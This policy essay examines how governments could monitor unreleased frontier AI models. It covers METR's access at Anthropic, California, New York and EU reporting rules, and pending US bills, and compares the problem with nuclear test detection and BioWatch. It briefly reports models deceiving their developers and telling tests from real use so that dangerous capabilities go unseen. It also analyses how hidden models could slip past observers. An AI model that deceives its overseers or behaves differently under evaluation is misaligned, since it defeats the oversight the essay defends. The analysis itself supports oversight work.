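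Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more lasting arrangement on 15 October, which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

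The arrangement could become part of a standing monitoring network, but only with several changes. The observers would have to stay permanently, because a new internal model can appear any week. They would need to test internal models themselves, as METR did in the February pilot, and see the records, as it did in the autumn. They would also need to repeat the same measurements on a schedule. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Even a good index would need maintenance, since Anthropic's benchmarks are already becoming too easy for its models.

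Observers at a single company cannot tell whether a change they see there is happening across the whole field. The difference between METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4 shows how much the choice of models can matter. A standing network would therefore need comparable data from every leading developer, and some might not provide it voluntarily.

A standing observer would also need someone to report to. METR can publish its findings, subject to redaction, but has no power to make a company act on them. A standing observer could instead send urgent findings to a designated government office within a few days and publish a fuller account later. That would require agreeing in advance on what counts as urgent, such as an internal model that exceeds the previous trend by a set amount.

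The work would need few people. METR's eleven weeks amount to about half a person-year. Six people at each of the four companies in the February pilot would total 24, though they would need to be specialists whom the companies would also like to hire.

### What developers must already report

As of early December 2026, the United States had no general federal requirement to report on internal AI models, but two states had passed laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can use the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose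 AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show they comply.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, internal use | The same developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | The same office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
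| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, notification | Developers whose models reach the compute threshold | That a model has reached it or will | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act, incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |

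California's law addresses internal models most directly. A large developer's published safety framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessment of those risks every quarter, even if nothing has gone wrong. However, the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. If the developer learned that a model had a new ability just after sending a summary, the state might not hear about it for three months.

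The incident rules require faster reporting but cover less. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large increase in a model's capabilities does not by itself require a report under these rules.

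The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will reach the compute threshold. This may happen before training ends, so the notice can provide earlier warning than an incident report. The notice is about compute and contains no measurement of what the model can do. The code's deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

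The code also asks developers to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market. If an internal model's capabilities jump, that may be months too late. Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to models on the EU market, and it is doubtful how far they cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Unlike the American states under these laws, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's documents are not enough to assess compliance. It can also demand technical access for this purpose.

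### Proposals for evaluators inside companies

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of the US Congress made in late 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, but a company could already have used the model internally for months by then.

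The SAFE AI Act deals with that period more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would depend on uncertain measurements like the one METR attempted at Anthropic. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models kept improving at twice their old rate, they would advance in that time as much as they used to in three years.

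None of the three proposals was law on 4 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Objections to access

The redactions show how seriously companies take the risk to trade secrets. Anthropic's argument is partly about safety, not only profit, because a published account of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same. One response is to give a public body access to the material withheld from the public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of having the assessment at all, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

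Giving a reader confidential access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. The science of measuring whether people might lose control of AI is young, and companies seldom make standard claims that an auditor could verify. If the methods are in dispute, other researchers need to see enough to find mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be to publish capability measurements in full but keep the techniques behind those capabilities secret, although Anthropic's redactions suggest the two are sometimes hard to separate.

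Wider access also gives thieves and spies more people and computers to target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Having observers work on the developer's own equipment, as Anthropic now does, avoids storing the most sensitive records at a second organisation. The added risk is then closer to that of hiring six more employees, which is routine for a company of this size.

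Observers may also become too close to the company they observe. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In May 2026 METR (2026) nevertheless judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Public criticism is good evidence of independence, but an evaluator that can lose its access at any time is in a weak position, and a legal right of entry would protect it better. The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators that right, though they too might hope to work in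 the industry later.

The hardest objection to answer is that observers see only what the company shows them. METR had to rely on Anthropic for its records and could not pursue the compute check after the company withdrew it. A company can mislead observers by accident, or it could deliberately leave a model off the list. Evaluators can compare benchmark scores with training records and staff accounts, which makes a false story harder to maintain. SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which gives outsiders another source of information. These safeguards would not help much if only a few people knew about a hidden model. To find it, observers would need the right to choose which of the company's computing records they inspect.

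## Where AI monitoring resembles nuclear test detection and where it differs

Aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet bomb without Soviet cooperation, while an observer inside an AI company sees mostly what the company discloses. Some differences between the two cases come from laws and agreements, which governments can change, but others come from physics or from how AI systems work, and no government can remove those.

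| Feature | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI | Physics or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable signature | Seismic wave, flash or debris, though a tester can weaken them | Power, heat and chips for large training runs; nothing that reveals capability | Physics |
| Distinct event | An explosion at one moment | Ability that builds up during and after training | Physics |
| Calibration on known cases | Announced tests, chemical explosions, earthquakes | Older models and timed human experts, but no model of known ability | Mostly physics |
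| Stable threshold | A kiloton never changes | The compute needed for a given ability falls every year | Physics |
| Consent of the watched party | Unnecessary for distant sensors | Necessary for unreleased models and internal records | Policy at home, partly physics abroad |
| Independent second sensors | Several unrelated physical effects | Several kinds of evidence, often from the same company | Mostly policy |
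| Agreed recipient and response | Agreed recipients, no agreed response | Scattered recipients, no agreed response | Policy |

### What governments cannot change

A nuclear explosion releases energy whether or not the tester wants anyone to notice. A large training run must also draw power and shed heat, but these are signs of computing, not of what the model has learned. The finished model is a file, and copying it produces no signal that a distant sensor could detect.

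AI monitors have one physical advantage because large data centres take a long time to build. The evidence is therefore strongest before the event, rather than just after it as with a nuclear test.

It is also unclear what event AI monitors should detect. Tracerlab could date the Soviet explosion to within an hour, but a model may gain an ability months after training, when somebody gives it better tools or data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They also expect that future models may keep learning while people use them, in which case a test at release would describe a model that has since changed. Monitors can choose an artificial event, such as the day a model becomes available to most of a company's employees, but that wouldn't establish when the model gained a particular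 ability.

Calibration is harder for AI partly because a model can respond to being tested, whereas rock transmits a seismic wave in the same way whether or not anyone is recording it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

An AI monitoring network would be easier to calibrate than a nuclear test detection network. A cooperative developer could start a large training run without telling the trackers, and a government could measure how many weeks they took to notice. It could also check whether observers inside the company found a model that managers had deliberately left off the list. The Air Force did this kind of practice with real bombs in 1948, in Operation Fitzwilliam.

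### What governments could change

Consent is less of an obstacle to monitoring domestic AI developers than it was to monitoring nuclear tests. The United States had no authority over Soviet territory, and the test-ban negotiators in Geneva argued for years about a handful of inspections. A government can pass a law requiring companies on its own soil to admit observers. Monitoring foreign developers without their consent is harder than detecting a Soviet test was in 1949, because aircraft outside a country's borders cannot collect benchmark scores from its data centres.

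The law could also make the evidence more independent by giving observers the right to run their own tests and choose which records to inspect. If a company supplies the benchmark scores, training records and staff interviews, they are not independent sources, because the company can mislead observers on all of them at once. A legal right to test and inspect would make that harder.

Nuclear monitoring is a weaker precedent for what happens after an alarm. The IMS sends its data to the member states, but they have no agreed response to a violation, and in 2026 they could not agree on whether one had occurred. In AI, state offices, the European Commission and American intelligence officials each receive part of the information, and nobody has settled what a government should do when a model's abilities increase suddenly.

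### Who has proposed standing AI monitoring

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early proposal for government monitoring of AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. They wrote that governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, and they considered this too slow and unsystematic. With continuous data, officials would also know when they needed to convene experts.

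They wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the main datasets and tools, while outside researchers did some of the work. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as competitions to measure progress in one area or a record of who controls computing power and talent. They predicted that without such a system, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and private interests would pay for measurements that suited them. The first prediction looks right for internal models, but the second is only partly right, since Britain and the United States now have public testing bodies.

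Whittlestone and Clark compared their proposal to inflation figures, traffic counts and health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unlike nuclear test detection, collecting such data doesn't involve looking for violations or secret sites. Under their proposal, governments would study what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to a company's internal information, the kind of access nuclear inspectors depend on. This limit made the plan easier to accept, but governments would miss a capability jump in an unreleased model.

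Their comparison still fits one part of the problem better than the one with a test ban. AI capabilities rise over time, so monitoring requires regular readings at least as much as an alarm. The nuclear comparison fits better when somebody has a reason to hide the readings.

Five years later, *The Closing Window* called for much more intrusive monitoring. It recommended mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, as well as whistleblower protection and tracking of other countries' progress. Governments would need this information before anyone built a system able to automate AI research, because once such systems existed, governments would have to monitor how people run them as well as how they train them. The paper also warned that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which is a reason to collect other evidence too.

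OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* appeared on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order on AI testing. It proposes that CAISI, the American testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model.

Because tests before release may not show governments how capabilities change over time, the blueprint adds periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. These would cover powerful internal models, security, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. This is close to a standing network, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in its design. The blueprint would also have Congress override state laws on these risks, and its incident reports would cover only deployed models.

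An international version is at an earlier stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists "ecosystem monitoring" among the areas that need research. This includes watching how people use computing power, tracing where models come from, and following the use of AI inside companies. The paper proposes secure systems that could keep outside authorities informed of internal uses that meet a regulatory threshold.

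More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on seismic monitoring for two decades before governments agreed on a test ban, was similarly international. But that group ran worldwide trials with shared data, whereas the Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. It acknowledges that there are still no basic measures of AI's role in AI research. It also acknowledges that a determined adversary can get around most monitoring methods, but compares them to fingerprints, which remain useful in forensic science even though criminals can avoid leaving them.

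These proposals borrow from arms control to different degrees. OpenAI suggests that the national AI safety institutes develop "confidence-building measures", a term also used in the CTBT, to help governments judge whether agreed safeguards work. The Singapore document describes hardware that could certify who is running what, where and how much, so that countries could check compliance with an agreement without seeing each other's secrets. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence borrows the most and would allow inspections of undeclared sites.

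Goemans and colleagues criticize model-focused governance, not the nuclear comparison, but their argument also gives reasons to be cautious about borrowing too much from nuclear test detection. A bomb has one yield, but what a model can do depends on who is using it and with what resources. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a particular kind of user could achieve with a model in a given time. An inspector could answer that question only for the users and resources that someone had thought to test.

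### BioWatch

All these proposals assume that a network built early will work when it is needed. BioWatch, the US air-sampling system for biological attacks, is a counterexample. Anthrax spores sent through the US mail in 2001 infected 22 people, five of whom died. President Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, says that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had collectors in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days.

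By 2015 BioWatch had about 600 collectors in more than 30 cities. Each one draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A technician then takes the filter to a laboratory, where staff copy selected stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. If a stretch matches a dangerous microbe, they test for other stretches from the same microbe and declare an alarm only if those match too. An alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the microbe enters the collector.

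From 2003 to 2014 the BioWatch laboratories declared 149 alarms, and none was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from harmless, naturally occurring relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a serious infection. Experts told GAO that before the program began, scientists had no reason to measure how common these relatives were.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that DHS officials denied the alarms were false positives, on the grounds that the system had detected something real. The system had detected real DNA but misidentified its source, which was not the microbe the laboratories were looking for.

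The false-alarm rate was very low. If each collector supplied one sample a day, the laboratories checked roughly two million samples in those years and raised a false alarm on about one in 13,000. But every alarm was false, because there were no attacks to find. In 2011 and 2012 DHS adopted a stricter criterion and tests that could recognise the harmless relatives, and there were no alarms between the last of these changes and the end of 2014. However, a stricter criterion usually also makes a test less sensitive, so the lack of alarms did not prove that BioWatch had become better at finding attacks.

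GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could detect. Officials said BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified how sensitive the equipment needed to be. Nobody can release a live biological weapon over a city as a test, so DHS used test chambers and harmless substitutes. It also ran computer simulations, but did not combine them with the best test results to work out which attacks the system would detect. GAO recommended that DHS establish the system's current capabilities before paying for improvements.

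By then DHS had spent heavily. The Los Angeles Times (2012) put the cost at about $1 billion, and the annual budget was nearly $87 million in 2015. DHS had also planned to replace the collectors with automatic laboratories that would give a result in under six hours. Federal News Network reported that the estimated cost rose from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion. DHS cancelled the upgrade in April 2014, after spending $61 million on it.

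The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) found that the network had hardly adapted and tested for only 6 of the 14 agents that a 2017 assessment had listed as threats. Local partners often left the collectors unsecured, and the program could not make them secure the machines because its agreements with them did not require it. In data for most of 2018 and 2019, the inspectors counted 906 samples lost through power failures, including unplugged machines. With 600 collectors, that is only about one sample in 400, so not testing for the other eight agents was probably the larger gap.

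BioWatch's managers had also stopped running full-scale exercises in 2018. These exercises had revealed that some laboratories had no backup staff, and that some important officials either didn't know about the meetings where an alarm is declared or weren't included in them.

Attempts to replace BioWatch have continued. GAO's *Biodefense* reports that the sensors proposed in one earlier effort could not tell dangerous agents from pollen or dust. HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an advisory group, expects patients arriving at hospitals would reveal an attack before BioWatch did.

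BioWatch has survived anyway. *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) argues that nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a flawed system that might one day have detected an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* reports that a reorganisation eliminated the office that ran BioWatch, but the 2027 budget request would still fund the program, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association.

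BioWatch has had some indirect benefits. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, its committees were the only place where Seattle's health and public safety leaders met regularly, and those meetings helped them respond quickly to COVID-19. But a city could hold such meetings without a network of air samplers.

### Why successful networks are easier to remember

BioWatch had difficulties despite the scientific skill behind it. Mauroni notes that the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories developed its technology, and Los Alamos had also designed Vela's radiation detectors. A more important difference is that the people monitoring nuclear tests had real explosions to learn from. Vela's detectors for explosions in space were an exception because they never had one to detect, but few people consider that part of Vela a disappointment.

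AFOAT-1 was also fortunate that alert 112 came as early as it did. If the Soviet Union had waited until mid-1953 to test a bomb, as intelligence analysts expected, the staff might have chased false alarms for another four years while budget committees cut their research. The program might then have looked much more like BioWatch, even with the same instruments.

People tend to choose successful networks as precedents for AI monitoring, which can make early networks look more reliable than they are. Suppose governments had built ten early networks and three had detected what they were meant to detect. If historians described all three successes but only one of the seven failures, a reader would find four cases and conclude that three-quarters of such networks work, when the true share was 30 per cent.

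The nuclear cases are not independent, because the later networks used methods and experience from the earlier ones. A fairer sample would start from old government budgets and include every network that a government funded before the event it was meant to detect, whatever became of it. The nuclear record shows that early monitoring can work, but without such a sample we cannot estimate how often it does.

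### A composite network for AI

No known measurement does for AI what filter papers did for atomic tests in 1949. A government could instead combine five weaker sources of evidence, most of which exist in some form.

| Source | What it would catch | How late | What would blind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware tracking | Large new data centres and movements of chips | Often months before a site opens | Small or hidden sites, smuggled chips, gains that need no new hardware |
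| Scheduled tests | Rises in the abilities tested | Days to weeks after testers get access, perhaps months after internal use begins | Tests that are too easy, models that recognise a test, untested abilities |
| Internal access | Jumps in unreleased models and faster AI research | Days to weeks, with permanent observers | Models or records that the company withholds |
| Staff reports | Hidden models, altered records, ignored warnings | Anywhere from hours to never | Small secretive teams, fear of dismissal |
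| Intelligence | Foreign projects, theft of models, chip smuggling | Unpredictable, sometimes before the event | Good secrecy, or analysts who expect nothing yet |

Suppose a developer opens a large data centre in January. Trackers have watched its construction and estimated how many chips it holds. In April the developer gives its staff a new model, and on-site observers run their standard tests that week. The model scores far above the trend. A government team repeats the tests with different tools, while the observers check whether the training records and known hardware can account for it. Within two or three weeks they could tell officials that a jump in capability had probably occurred, possibly months before the model's release.

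The same jump at an uncooperative foreign company would be much harder to find. Trackers might still see the data centre, and intelligence agencies might learn something from purchases, intercepted messages or an informant, but testers would have to wait until the company released the model. The network would therefore cover domestic companies much better than foreign ones, unless governments agreed to exchange information.

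Combining sources helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that after a jump inside a company, observers have a 60 per cent chance of noticing within a month, a staff report has a 30 per cent chance of revealing it, and intelligence has a 20 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, at least one source succeeds with probability

1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78

If the company hides the model from the observers, their 60 per cent disappears and the total falls to 44 per cent. If it also limits knowledge of the model to a small team, so that the chance of a staff report drops to 5 per cent, the total falls to 24 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how one decision by a company can disable several sources at once. Staff reports therefore deserve more attention than their informality suggests, and both OpenAI and *The Closing Window* call for legal protection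 for employees who make them.

Human sources are useful only if somebody considers them. Before the first Soviet test, the CIA's estimates office failed to consider the reports on German calcium. A network for AI would need someone whose job includes comparing staff reports and intelligence with test scores and hardware data.

A government could start such a network by voluntary agreement and add legal powers later, much as the IMS has operated provisionally for decades. Six observers at each of four companies would cost $12 million a year, even at half a million dollars each. That is about a sixth of BioWatch's average annual budget between 2018 and 2020. Satellite tracking, government tests and intelligence would add to the cost.

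The experience of BioWatch suggests that the government should set a testable target before spending more, for example that observers report nine out of ten rises of a given size within 30 days. It could then run the surprise exercises with unannounced training runs and unlisted models. These exercises can use real models, whereas biological monitors cannot rehearse with a real attack.

### Would the warning come too late?

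The Soviet Union's first atomic test did not immediately give it an arsenal, so a report several days later was still early. A new AI model can be useful, or dangerous, as soon as it exists, and its developer can run many copies at once. A delay of a few weeks in detecting a new model could therefore matter much more.

The delay depends on how sharply progress changes. Suppose that a capability used to double every D₁ months and now doubles every D₂ months, and that a test result can be wrong by e doublings. The new trend stands out from the old one after about

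e / (1/D₂ − 1/D₁) months

If measurements can be off by one doubling, the change in the doubling time for hacking capability between AISI's two estimates takes about 11 months to become clear. A fall in the doubling time from 4.7 months to 2 would take about three and a half months. Monitoring therefore detects the most alarming accelerations soonest, but the capability would still grow more than threefold in that time, and delays in access or publication would allow further growth.

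For this reason, a network should also watch for causes of faster progress, such as the share of research that AI does and the computing power a company gives it. The Singapore document lists similar measures as still to be developed. They may give earlier warning than test scores, but they are less certain because more AI labour does not always produce better models.

Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Monitoring can shorten the wait for evidence, though it cannot remove the dilemma.

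### Would it leak secrets?

A list of unreleased models and their abilities would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and detailed records of how a company trains its models would be even more valuable. METR ran into this problem when it assessed Anthropic, which withheld much of the evidence from publication.

AI monitors could borrow the Group of Scientific Experts' division between basic measurements and full recordings. Companies would routinely report a few figures, such as the date when a model became available to staff, its training compute and its scores on standard tests. Observers would examine fuller records only when something in the figures needed explaining, and would do so on the company's own computers.

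Hardware that certifies what a chip is doing could reduce disclosure further, but engineers still have to make it efficient and fit it into data centres. None of these methods removes the risk entirely, because a competitor can learn from even a single score that something is possible. A government would have to weigh that against the risk of learning about a dangerous ability only after the company has released the model or somebody has stolen it.

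### Would anyone act on it?

An alarm is of limited use if officials have not decided how to respond to it. BioWatch had local committees to judge each alarm, but its exercises still showed that some people did not know their roles. AI monitoring has fewer such arrangements. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would pass its findings to policymakers, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

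Governments may struggle to agree in advance on a drastic response, such as stopping a company's research, because the evidence will often be ambiguous. They could more easily agree on small first steps. A second team could repeat the tests within a week, a named official could receive a briefing, and other developers could check whether their own models had the same ability. If the ability was hacking, the government could warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. AFOAT-1 had a similar routine in 1949, when a high reading at first led only to more flights and analysis.

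A network that never leads to action could also do harm by reassuring people who assume somebody is watching. That risk would grow if officials kept paying for the network because they feared blame for closing it. A law could counter this by requiring the operators to publish the results of their surprise exercises every year and ending the funding if they repeatedly missed their target.
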